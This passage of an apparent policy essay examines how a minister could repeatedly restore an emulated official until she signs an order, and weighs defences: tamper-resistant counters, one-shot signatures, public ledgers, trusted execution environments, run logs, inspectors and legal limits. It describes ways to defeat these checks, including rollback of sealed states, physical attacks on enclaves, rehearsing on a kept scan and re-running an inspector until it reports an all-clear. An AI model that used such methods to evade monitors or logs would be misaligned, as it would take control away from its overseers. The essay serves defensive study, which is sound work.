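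Sassoon resigned on 13 February. The department moved the case to its public integrity section in Washington, and several senior lawyers there resigned too. Hagan Scotten, a prosecutor on the Manhattan team, wrote in his resignation letter that he expected Bove to find someone to file the motion eventually, but that he would never do it himself. On 14 February, after at least seven resignations, a veteran prosecutor agreed to sign the motion, and Bove signed it as well. Reuters reported that the prosecutor agreed in order to spare his colleagues.

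The refusals had delayed the order by four days. But federal prosecutors need a judge's permission to drop an indictment, and by then news organisations had published the letters. Because the department and the mayor both wanted the case dropped, Judge Dale Ho appointed an outside lawyer, Paul Clement, to advise him. On 2 April Ho ruled that a court couldn't make the department prosecute, but he dismissed the charges permanently, as Clement had recommended. He reasoned that otherwise people would think the mayor's freedom depended on carrying out the administration's immigration policy. The department could no longer revive the case but still got it dropped, so the outcome was much less favourable to those who refused than in 1973. Ho's decision may not have depended on the resignations. A judge could have asked the same questions without them, though he would have had less information.

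In both cases, the people the government approached later all knew that others had already refused. This made some of them more reluctant, and it probably gave the person who finally signed in 2025 a reason to end the matter. An emulated registrar who signs on her 300th run, however, believes nobody has refused.

### Repeated prosecution

Many legal systems stop the state from prosecuting someone again because it dislikes the verdict. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment forbids putting a person in jeopardy twice for the same offence, and the Supreme Court explained why in *Green v. United States* (1957). A jury in Washington had convicted Everett Green of arson and second-degree murder after a fatal fire, without giving a verdict on first-degree murder. He appealed and won a new trial, but the prosecutors used it to charge him with first-degree murder again. The second jury convicted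 him, and the judge sentenced him to death.

The Supreme Court overturned the conviction by five votes to four. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a state with all its resources should not be able to make repeated attempts to convict someone. Such attempts put the person through embarrassment, expense and an ordeal, keep him anxious, and make it more likely that he will be found guilty even if he is innocent. If juries wrongly convicted an innocent defendant 5 per cent of the time and the state could keep trying him, fourteen trials would give it a better than even chance of convicting him.

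Black's last reason applies closely to the minister's re-runs, because even an official who is nearly always right will give a wrong answer if asked enough times. His other reasons fit less well. A defendant remembers his earlier trials, but the registrar doesn't remember refusing, although each copy may have an ordeal of its own. The rule also protects the person on trial, who knows that the state is trying again and can object, whereas the registrar's refusal protects voters, who won't know that the minister has asked her more than once.

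American law does allow some second attempts. Prosecutors may retry a defendant if the jury can't agree, and they can usually retry someone who has successfully appealed a conviction. The four dissenting judges thought the rule on appeals should have covered Green. Repeating an order isn't always an abuse. An official may have misread it, or the minister may have found better evidence. But a second trial takes place in open court, where the defence knows what happened in the first. When the minister restores the registrar, he removes her earlier answer and the reasons for it, so she can't ask him what has changed.

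### Whether the check was worth much

A sceptic could say that conscience seldom stopped anyone. Most participants in the standard version of Milgram's experiment obeyed. Rulers appoint and promote loyal officials and remove the rest, and in both 1973 and 2025 someone agreed to sign. If each of the twenty officials already obeys 99.9 per cent of the time, all twenty will carry out an order 98 per cent of the time without any re-runs, so restoring them would gain the controller almost nothing.

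This is a strong reply for ordinary abuses, where the ruler can usually find a willing clerk. It is weaker for the orders that matter most, such as shooting at a crowd or cancelling an election, because far more people are likely to refuse and the ruler needs many to obey at once. The table suggests that re-running helps the ruler most where officials used to be the most reliable check. If an order needs twenty officials and each would obey only half the time, it has almost no chance of being carried out, but ten tries at each official make success almost certain. The sceptic also counts only the orders that rulers gave, which leaves out those they thought too risky to give.

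### The people who run the machines

The minister probably can't do all this alone. Somebody has to keep the snapshots, change the random seeds, start the copies and delete those that refuse. These operators are living people, so he can't restore them to an earlier state when they refuse. If he needs five of them and each independently agrees with a probability of 90 per cent, all five will agree 59 per cent of the time. The five operators can still stop him, but they are a weaker check than the twenty officials because there are fewer of them.

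An operator could be a better witness than the registrar in one respect, because she remembers at most one refusal and he may have records of 300. Those records would include her reasons in her own words and the minister's changes to the order after each refusal. If the operator took them to a newspaper, the minister would have more trouble explaining them than explaining a resignation.

But the operators' position makes them less likely to refuse. The minister doesn't have to tell them what the runs are for, and restoring a snapshot may look like routine testing. They never meet the voters, and somebody else signs the order. Milgram's participants also obeyed more readily when somebody else gave the shocks. If each of the five operators has a 99 per cent chance of agreeing, all five will agree about 95 per cent of the time. The minister could also automate the work, or give it to emulations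 that he re-runs until they obey. Eventually he might need only a machine that carries out his instructions. Sharp's observation that closer control requires more helpers would then no longer hold. How far he could get without anyone noticing depends on the technical and legal protections around the hardware.

### More direct ways to be obeyed

The last reply is that nobody who could do this would bother. A country that can emulate a brain may also have AI systems that do whatever their owner tells them, and giving one of them the registrar's job would be easier. Forethought's paper on lock-in says that owners could design such systems to pursue a single goal, test them in many simulated situations and perhaps read their thoughts, none of which an employer can do with people. If the minister had a workforce like that, the registrar's conscience would no longer be a check on the minister,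 because the registrar would not be doing the job.

Re-running might still come before reliably loyal minds, because restarting a saved mind doesn't require understanding how it works, while building a reliably loyal one does. Loyal systems may also be harder to introduce openly, since Forethought expects pressure for AI in government to follow the law and not just its leaders' instructions.

A minister with perfectly obedient machines could still have a use for the registrar, because voters and judges trust her. Sharp lists authority, the belief that a ruler is entitled to obedience, as the first source of power, and an obedient machine adds little authority by approving its owner's orders. If the most scrupulous official in the country signs the purge, many people will conclude that the names should have been removed from the roll. They will reason that she would have refused if anything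 were wrong, when in fact she did refuse in 299 of the 300 runs.

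## Whether repeated runs can be prevented or exposed

Voters would think differently of the registrar's signature if they knew about her 299 refusals. The minister can hide them because he needs nobody's permission to restore her and no record of the discarded runs exists outside his machines. Engineers could try to make restoring her impossible, and a law could require him to report each restoration, but each remedy depends on a person or device he doesn't control.

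### Sealing the mind

Paul Christiano warned about rewinding in *Secure homes for digital people*, and much of the essay describes a way to prevent it. His design starts with a virtual home that the digital person controls in every detail. She decides whether to hear a message and in what form, she has private storage and computers she can trust, and she can pause herself for as long as she likes, even permanently. In such a home the registrar would be safe from direct tampering with her mood or surroundings, but the minister could still send her a forged court ruling.

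The home protects her only if whoever runs it can't get inside. Christiano would use indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still works but hides what goes on in it. Formally, the technique guarantees only that nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that always give the same outputs. It applies to a fixed calculation, but a mind keeps running, so he would scramble a controller program that holds a secret key and performs one step at a time.

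The person running the machine gives this program the registrar's encrypted state and the next input. The program checks that the state carries its own signature, decrypts it and works out the next state and any reply. Then it encrypts and signs the new state and returns it. If the minister alters one digit of the stored file, the check fails and the registrar doesn't run.

But the file from eight o'clock has a valid signature, so he can keep a copy and give it to the program twice, with a different order each time. The program can't tell that it has seen the file before, because everything it could check comes from him. Encryption stops him from reading or editing her, but on an ordinary computer it can't stop him from copying, restoring or deleting her.

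It would also be expensive. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that one emulation would need the computing power of 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. The table applies the slowdowns Christiano discusses to those prices, for an emulation that would run at normal human speed without protection.

| Slowdown | Time for an hour of the registrar's work | Cost of that hour |
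|---|---|---|
| None | 1 hour | $20,000 to $80,000 |
| 2 times | 2 hours | $40,000 to $160,000 |
| 10 times | 10 hours | $200,000 to $800,000 |
| 10,000 times | about 14 months | $200 million to $800 million |
| 10 billion times | about 1.1 million years | $200 trillion to $800 trillion |

The last row is roughly Christiano's figure for scrambling everything with present methods. He hopes to scramble only a small part, which would check work that other machines do on encrypted data. He wouldn't be surprised by a slowdown of a factor of 2, but he also finds 10 or 10,000 plausible, and he expects the protection to stay too expensive for most digital people. An unprotected registrar would cost less to run, so a minister would have a legitimate budgetary reason to choose the one he can restore.

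### A counter outside the mind

To guard against the registrar being restored, Christiano adds a small tamper-resistant device that holds a secret key and a counter. Every input for the registrar must go through the device, which signs it together with the counter's current number and then raises the number by one. The registrar accepts an input only if it carries the number she is waiting for.

Suppose that by eight o'clock on Monday the registrar has received 5,000 inputs and is waiting for number 5,001. The device signs the minister's order as 5,001, and she refuses it. The minister restores the eight o'clock snapshot and writes a more persuasive order, which the device signs as 5,002. The restored registrar is still waiting for 5,001, so the new order doesn't reach her. She will accept only the original order with its original signature, and when she reads it she refuses in the same words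 as before.

She repeats the same refusal on every run only if her random numbers stay the same. If the minister could supply new ones without the device's signature, he could give order 5,001 to a thousand copies of the snapshot and resample as freely as before. The random numbers have to come from inside the encrypted state or count as inputs that need signing. To keep runs identical, engineers also have to fix the order in which the processors add numbers.

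Exact replay has a legitimate use. After a crash, an emulated mind's operators can start from an old snapshot and feed her every signed input since then until she catches up. Copying also works if she agrees to it. She needs the second device's public key to check its signatures, and the device's manufacturer vouches for that key. Christiano adds that a trusted outsider could sign the inputs instead, if she waited for a round trip for each new one. A court could serve as that outsider.

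He calls the resulting guarantee a single timeline. It leaves the minister in the same position as he would be in with a living official. The minister can try again on Tuesday with a better forgery, but the emulated official will remember Monday. If there was a 1 per cent chance that she would sign on Monday, he gets that chance only once.

### Devices that reveal one of two secrets

A device that keeps a key and counts reliably may be hard to build, so Christiano also describes a simpler kind. It holds two secrets and will reveal either one, but never both. A trusted manufacturer makes many of these devices, each with a serial number, and signs the secrets so that the registrar can recognise them.

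At any moment she has a list of 100 devices that will authorise her next step. The minister sends her a message and the serial numbers of 100 new devices for the step after that. She runs both through a hash function, which turns any text into a short, unpredictable string, here 100 ones and zeros, and announces the string. He must then get each device on her list to reveal the secret that matches its digit, so if the seventh digit is 0, the seventh device must reveal its "0" secret. She takes the step only after she has checked all 100 secrets.

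If he restores her and sends another message, the new string will differ from the old one in about half its places. In each of those places he needs the secret that the device has permanently withheld, so he can't answer.

He could look for a second message that gives the same string. For a message he has already sent, that would take about 10<sup>30</sup> tries. But if he prepared both versions beforehand, changing harmless words in each until a pair matched, he would need only about 10<sup>15</sup>, which today's computers can manage. A real system would therefore need more than 100 devices for each step. Even at 100, a registrar who received a message every minute of an eight-hour day would need 48,000 a day.

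### The quantum version

Both designs depend on trusting whoever made the devices. Christiano thinks a quantum computer could probably remove the need for that trust, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. Before each step, the registrar's sealed software would require a small quantum computer to irreversibly transform a secret the two share and prove that it had done so. He gives the idea "at least 85% odds" of working, but says it needs new analysis from an expert. The scheme would fail if an attacker had a quantum computer large enough to run the whole home. Every new input would also have to pass through a quantum machine.

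Cryptographers have since made progress on a closely related tool, the one-shot signature, which uses a quantum key that is destroyed when it signs a message, so even the person who made the key can't sign with it twice. Researchers proposed the idea in 2020, but their security proof contained an apparently fatal error. *On One-Shot Signatures, Quantum vs Classical Binding, and Obfuscating Permutations* (Shmueli and Zhandry, 2025) gave the first construction with a proof that rests on widely studied assumptions. If the registrar accepted only messages signed with one-shot keys, and each message had to name the key for the next one, the minister couldn't send her two different orders from the same snapshot, even if he made all the keys himself.

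Nobody can build one-shot signatures yet. Huang and Vaikuntanathan (2025), in *A Simple and Efficient One-Shot Signature Scheme*, cut the size of the quantum key from about the fourth power of the security level to about its square. At the common level of 128, ignoring constant factors, the key shrinks from about 268 million quantum bits to about 16,000. They name the computationally demanding obfuscation as the remaining bottleneck. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) describes another construction, but it needs a quantum form of obfuscation that has no practical implementation.

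### What a single timeline leaves open

These schemes don't protect the registrar from copies made before she adopted them. The scan is such a copy, and the technicians who made it held her whole mind in readable form. If the minister has kept the scan, he can run it a thousand times in private, find a wording that nearly always works, and send that wording once to the protected registrar. Her counter would rise by one, and her signature would be genuine. His rehearsals would become less reliable as she gained experience the old copy lacked, but an order that worked in 95 per cent of runs on the copy might well work on her. One reader of Christiano's essay pointed out that an attacker could also train a computer model on her messages and practise on that.

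A controller who makes the hardware can cheat more simply. He could build two devices with the same key, or one device whose counter he can turn back, and certify them himself as the manufacturer. If the government supplies the devices, the registrar has only the government's word that they are sound.

Christiano also worries that someone might persuade a digital person to hand over her own source code, and suggests designing the home so that she can't read the code. Software bugs are another danger because an attacker can try trillions of inputs to find one, though a simple, carefully built home might have none.

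The scheme doesn't prevent deletion, and it makes deletion more final. An old snapshot of a protected registrar is useless without every signed input she has received since. If the minister destroys those records, her friends can't revive her from a backup, because the scheme is designed to stop that kind of restoring.

### A public ledger

Another reader of the essay suggested that digital people could detect repeats themselves by insisting on access to a blockchain, a public record that many computers extend together. On some blockchains, adding an entry takes so much computing that rewriting past entries is very expensive.

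The registrar would post to the record her name, a fingerprint of her current state and a pointer to her previous post, then wait until many more entries had been added. If she found that other runs of her had posted from the same morning, she would know that the minister was re-running her and could refuse to continue. A mind with a policy for repeated runs needs this proof. The copies could also leave one another encrypted messages, and outsiders could estimate from her posts how many different runs there had been.

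The registrar should post her fingerprint after reading the order and before answering it, when a change in the wording or the random numbers will change the fingerprint. If a hundred copies post before they read the order, they are still identical and will post the same fingerprint, so they will look like one registrar.

The minister's obvious response is to show her an old copy of the ledger that ends before her earlier posts. She would then wait for new entries, and he would have to produce them himself for every separate run, which takes a great deal of computing. The ledger therefore limits how many different runs he can get from a given amount of computing, but a government with enough machines could still do them. This only works if she can check the entries on a computer he can't alter, so she needs the sealed home first.

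### What present machines protect

Some present-day computers can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that shields the program's memory from the machine's operator and lets a distant customer check which code is running. These areas resemble a crude version of the registrar's home and have the same gap. Data that the program saves to disk lies outside the protected area, so an operator can later give the program an authentic but outdated version.

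Engineers call the missing property state continuity. In *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025) describe the usual remedy, which is close to Christiano's counter. The program seals each saved state with the current value of a hardware counter that only goes up, and it rejects any state whose value is out of date. Early versions of Intel's protected areas included trusted counters, but the newer designs from Intel and AMD don't, so customers have to add a separate module or a counter service.

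Remedies are limited. According to *Rollbaccine* (2025), earlier remedies detect a restored state without recovering from it, work only for particular programs, or require developers to rewrite their software. *Chimera* (2026) still lists the lack of state continuity as a weakness of these environments.

The minister also has the machine in his building, and physical access can be enough to defeat its protections. In 2025 researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham broke Intel's and AMD's protections with cheap equipment and brief access to the inside of a server. They said an attacker might get that access through maintenance staff or government surveillance, and that the flaw was in the hardware and had no easy fix. After another team reported a similar weakness that autumn, AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025)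 that it planned no fix because it had never claimed to protect against physical attacks. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). The security writer Bruce Schneier objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that such protections are supposed to withstand exactly this kind of physical access.

These products were designed to protect customers from a hacker or a dishonest employee at the data centre, but the registrar has to guard against the data centre's owner. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets out what chips would need in order to resist the strongest attackers, finds gaps in current chips and warns that new security features take years to develop.

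Proposals for stronger hardware come mostly from people who want governments to be able to verify how companies use AI chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a sealed enclosure that erases its secret keys if someone tries to open it, and can also disable the chip. If the emulated registrar depended on such a key, opening the enclosure would end her run for good, and the minister would lose her without getting the names off the roll.

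A cheaper enclosure only shows that someone has opened it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers this useful where inspectors can visit and misuse doesn't have to be stopped immediately. It isn't enough for a purge shortly before an election, because the damage takes an hour and the inspector may not come for a month. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests combining several protections so that each can trigger the others. Independently certified enclosures already exist for small cryptographic processors, but they are hard to adapt to large chips, partly because those chips give off so much heat. The registrar's counter would be small, so it might be the easiest part to protect.

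### Who looks after the hardware

Someone still has to make these devices, keep them and decide who may use them. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, starts from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability, under which one person is vulnerable to another if she needs something that only he can supply and that he is free to withhold. An emulation needs computing time to exist, so she is about as vulnerable as a small child, and may remain so forever.

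A government could license and inspect people who run emulations, and punish abuse. Chomanski doubts this would be enough, because the regulators would be as self-interested and poorly informed as the people they supervised. He cites studies that found no effect on children's wellbeing from child protection investigations. Anders Sandberg has proposed giving emulations legal ownership of their hardware, backed by encryption and tamper-resistant machines, but Chomanski replies that ordinary people would have to enforce that too. Voters could in theory hold the enforcers to account, but he expects most to know and care too little to do so.

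He would rather let emulations choose who protects them. If they earned money, they could pay competing agencies for protection, and an agency that found a rival's client in trouble might gain a customer. They might also choose their citizenship, so countries would compete for their taxes. People could sign up with an agency before the scan, which would help with the problem of early copies.

Being able to choose a host does little to protect someone who doesn't know what has happened to her. The restored registrar thinks it is an ordinary Monday and has no reason to leave. If she does leave, her old host may keep the snapshot. An agency would need evidence of its own, such as a counter in its own vault. The agency would also need to be out of the minister's reach, since a government can tax, license or raid any firm on its territory. Keeping the counter with a foreign agency would protect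 the registrar better, but few governments would accept that for their own electoral roll.

Chomanski suggests another arrangement for emulated animals, which can't complain. Anyone could sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. This would suit the registrar's case fairly well, because an operator who knew about the 300 runs would have a financial reason to come forward, even if the registrar didn't know she had been wronged.

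Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, link the danger of emulation to whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. They think emulation would be comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights over computing time, but destabilising if thieves can easily steal it. That is sensible where the threat is theft, but the minister already owns the computing time, and good ordinary security would help him keep out a journalist, a rescuer or an inspector. Their tentative advice to develop the technology openly is more useful to the registrar, because outsiders could then examine the software that is supposed to protect her.

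### Inspectors and logs

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose that society should be able to govern what happens on any hardware capable of running a digital mind, including private computers. Otherwise, they say, an owner could copy, imprison or kill such minds unseen. To protect privacy, they suggest a digital inspector with full access that reports whether a crime is taking place and then discards its memory of everything else. The inspector's code would be published so that everyone could check it.

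An inspector like this has the same weakness as the registrar. If the minister runs the inspection on his own machines, he can restore the inspector after an unfavourable report and try again. If each inspection had a 1 per cent chance of a mistaken all-clear, 299 inspections would give him a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one. The inspector would need a single timeline of its own, or hardware that the minister can't touch.

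Living inspectors could look for signs outside the computer, such as energy use, which Chomanski mentions as a way to find secret laboratories. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so on the estimate above one emulation would need 7 to 28 megawatts, and a thousand at once would need 7 to 28 gigawatts, which nobody could hide. Better chips would reduce this. But the minister can run his copies one after another, and 300 one-hour runs would look from outside like one registrar working for twelve and a half days.

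A log of runs would show more. Burke and colleagues built a system called Rebound for ordinary cloud software, whose administrators often have good reasons to restore an earlier version. Rebound allows a restore only when a stated policy permits it. A separate monitor records who restored what and why, in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed, and binds that record into the later state. They tested Rebound on a service for releasing software, where it added less than a second to simple jobs and under 5 per cent to the running time of complicated ones. A version for emulations could attach the history to every document the registrar signed, so that a judge could see 299 restores before the signature.

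Rebound assumes that the hardware is sound and that someone other than the abuser sets the policy. If the minister sets the policy, the log will show his 299 restores as authorised "for testing". He could also avoid the log entirely if he had an unprotected copy.

Auditors would also want to see what the registrar said. Bostrom and Shulman recommend that operators of today's most advanced AI systems permanently store each system's full state when they shut it down, and think about 0.1 per cent of the budget is a reasonable amount to spend. Where that costs too much, they would keep the inputs and random seeds needed to reconstruct the system exactly. For the registrar, this would make deletion more like a pause and preserve each refusal, which an auditor could still replay under the counter scheme. But Bostrom and Shulman also hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much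 experience, so an auditor who replayed Monday would make her go through it again.

### Legal limits after a refusal

A law could forbid a controller from restoring an official to a moment before she refused an order, much as the rule against double jeopardy limits repeated trials. It would need exceptions for crashes and corrupted files. The controller could still ask her again, but she would have to remember her refusal, or at least see a true record of it and her reasons. Bostrom and Shulman propose that an AI capable of informed consent should work only with that consent, but they warn that consent isn't a reliable safeguard when someone has engineered it. Consent to one run also doesn't cover the others. If a registrar is restored to eight o'clock on the same Monday 300 times, her agreement to work in one run isn't agreement to the other 299.

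They also suggest letting earlier saved states of a mind approve or veto later changes to it. Before a purge took effect, a court could run the registrar from a state saved before the order, show her the full history and ask whether the signature represents her. Restoring her would then be a safeguard, provided that the court did it, not the minister, and ran her only once.

The law's best means of enforcement would be to have courts treat any signed order as void unless it came with a complete log of the runs. The minister would then gain little from 300 runs, because the log would expose them. This would work for an electoral roll, which judges can correct, but it would do much less about an emulated soldier who fires on the 300th run, because no court can reverse the shooting.

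Each of these rules can restrain a minister if the courts, auditors and press remain independent of him. But if the same people command the courts, the device factory and the data centre, they can break the law, forge the log and choose the inspector. Bostrom and Shulman say that better coordination technology could make despots harder to overthrow. They recommend that several parts of society jointly control automated security and military forces from the start, and the same could apply to restoring emulated officials. A court, the opposition and the ministry might each hold part of a key, so that every restore would need the agreement of all three.

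Such an arrangement has to exist before anyone scans the registrar. Its members would have to watch the scan, install the counter and see the readable files destroyed. This is because a state that had kept a copy could run it at any time, and nobody can prove that no copy exists.
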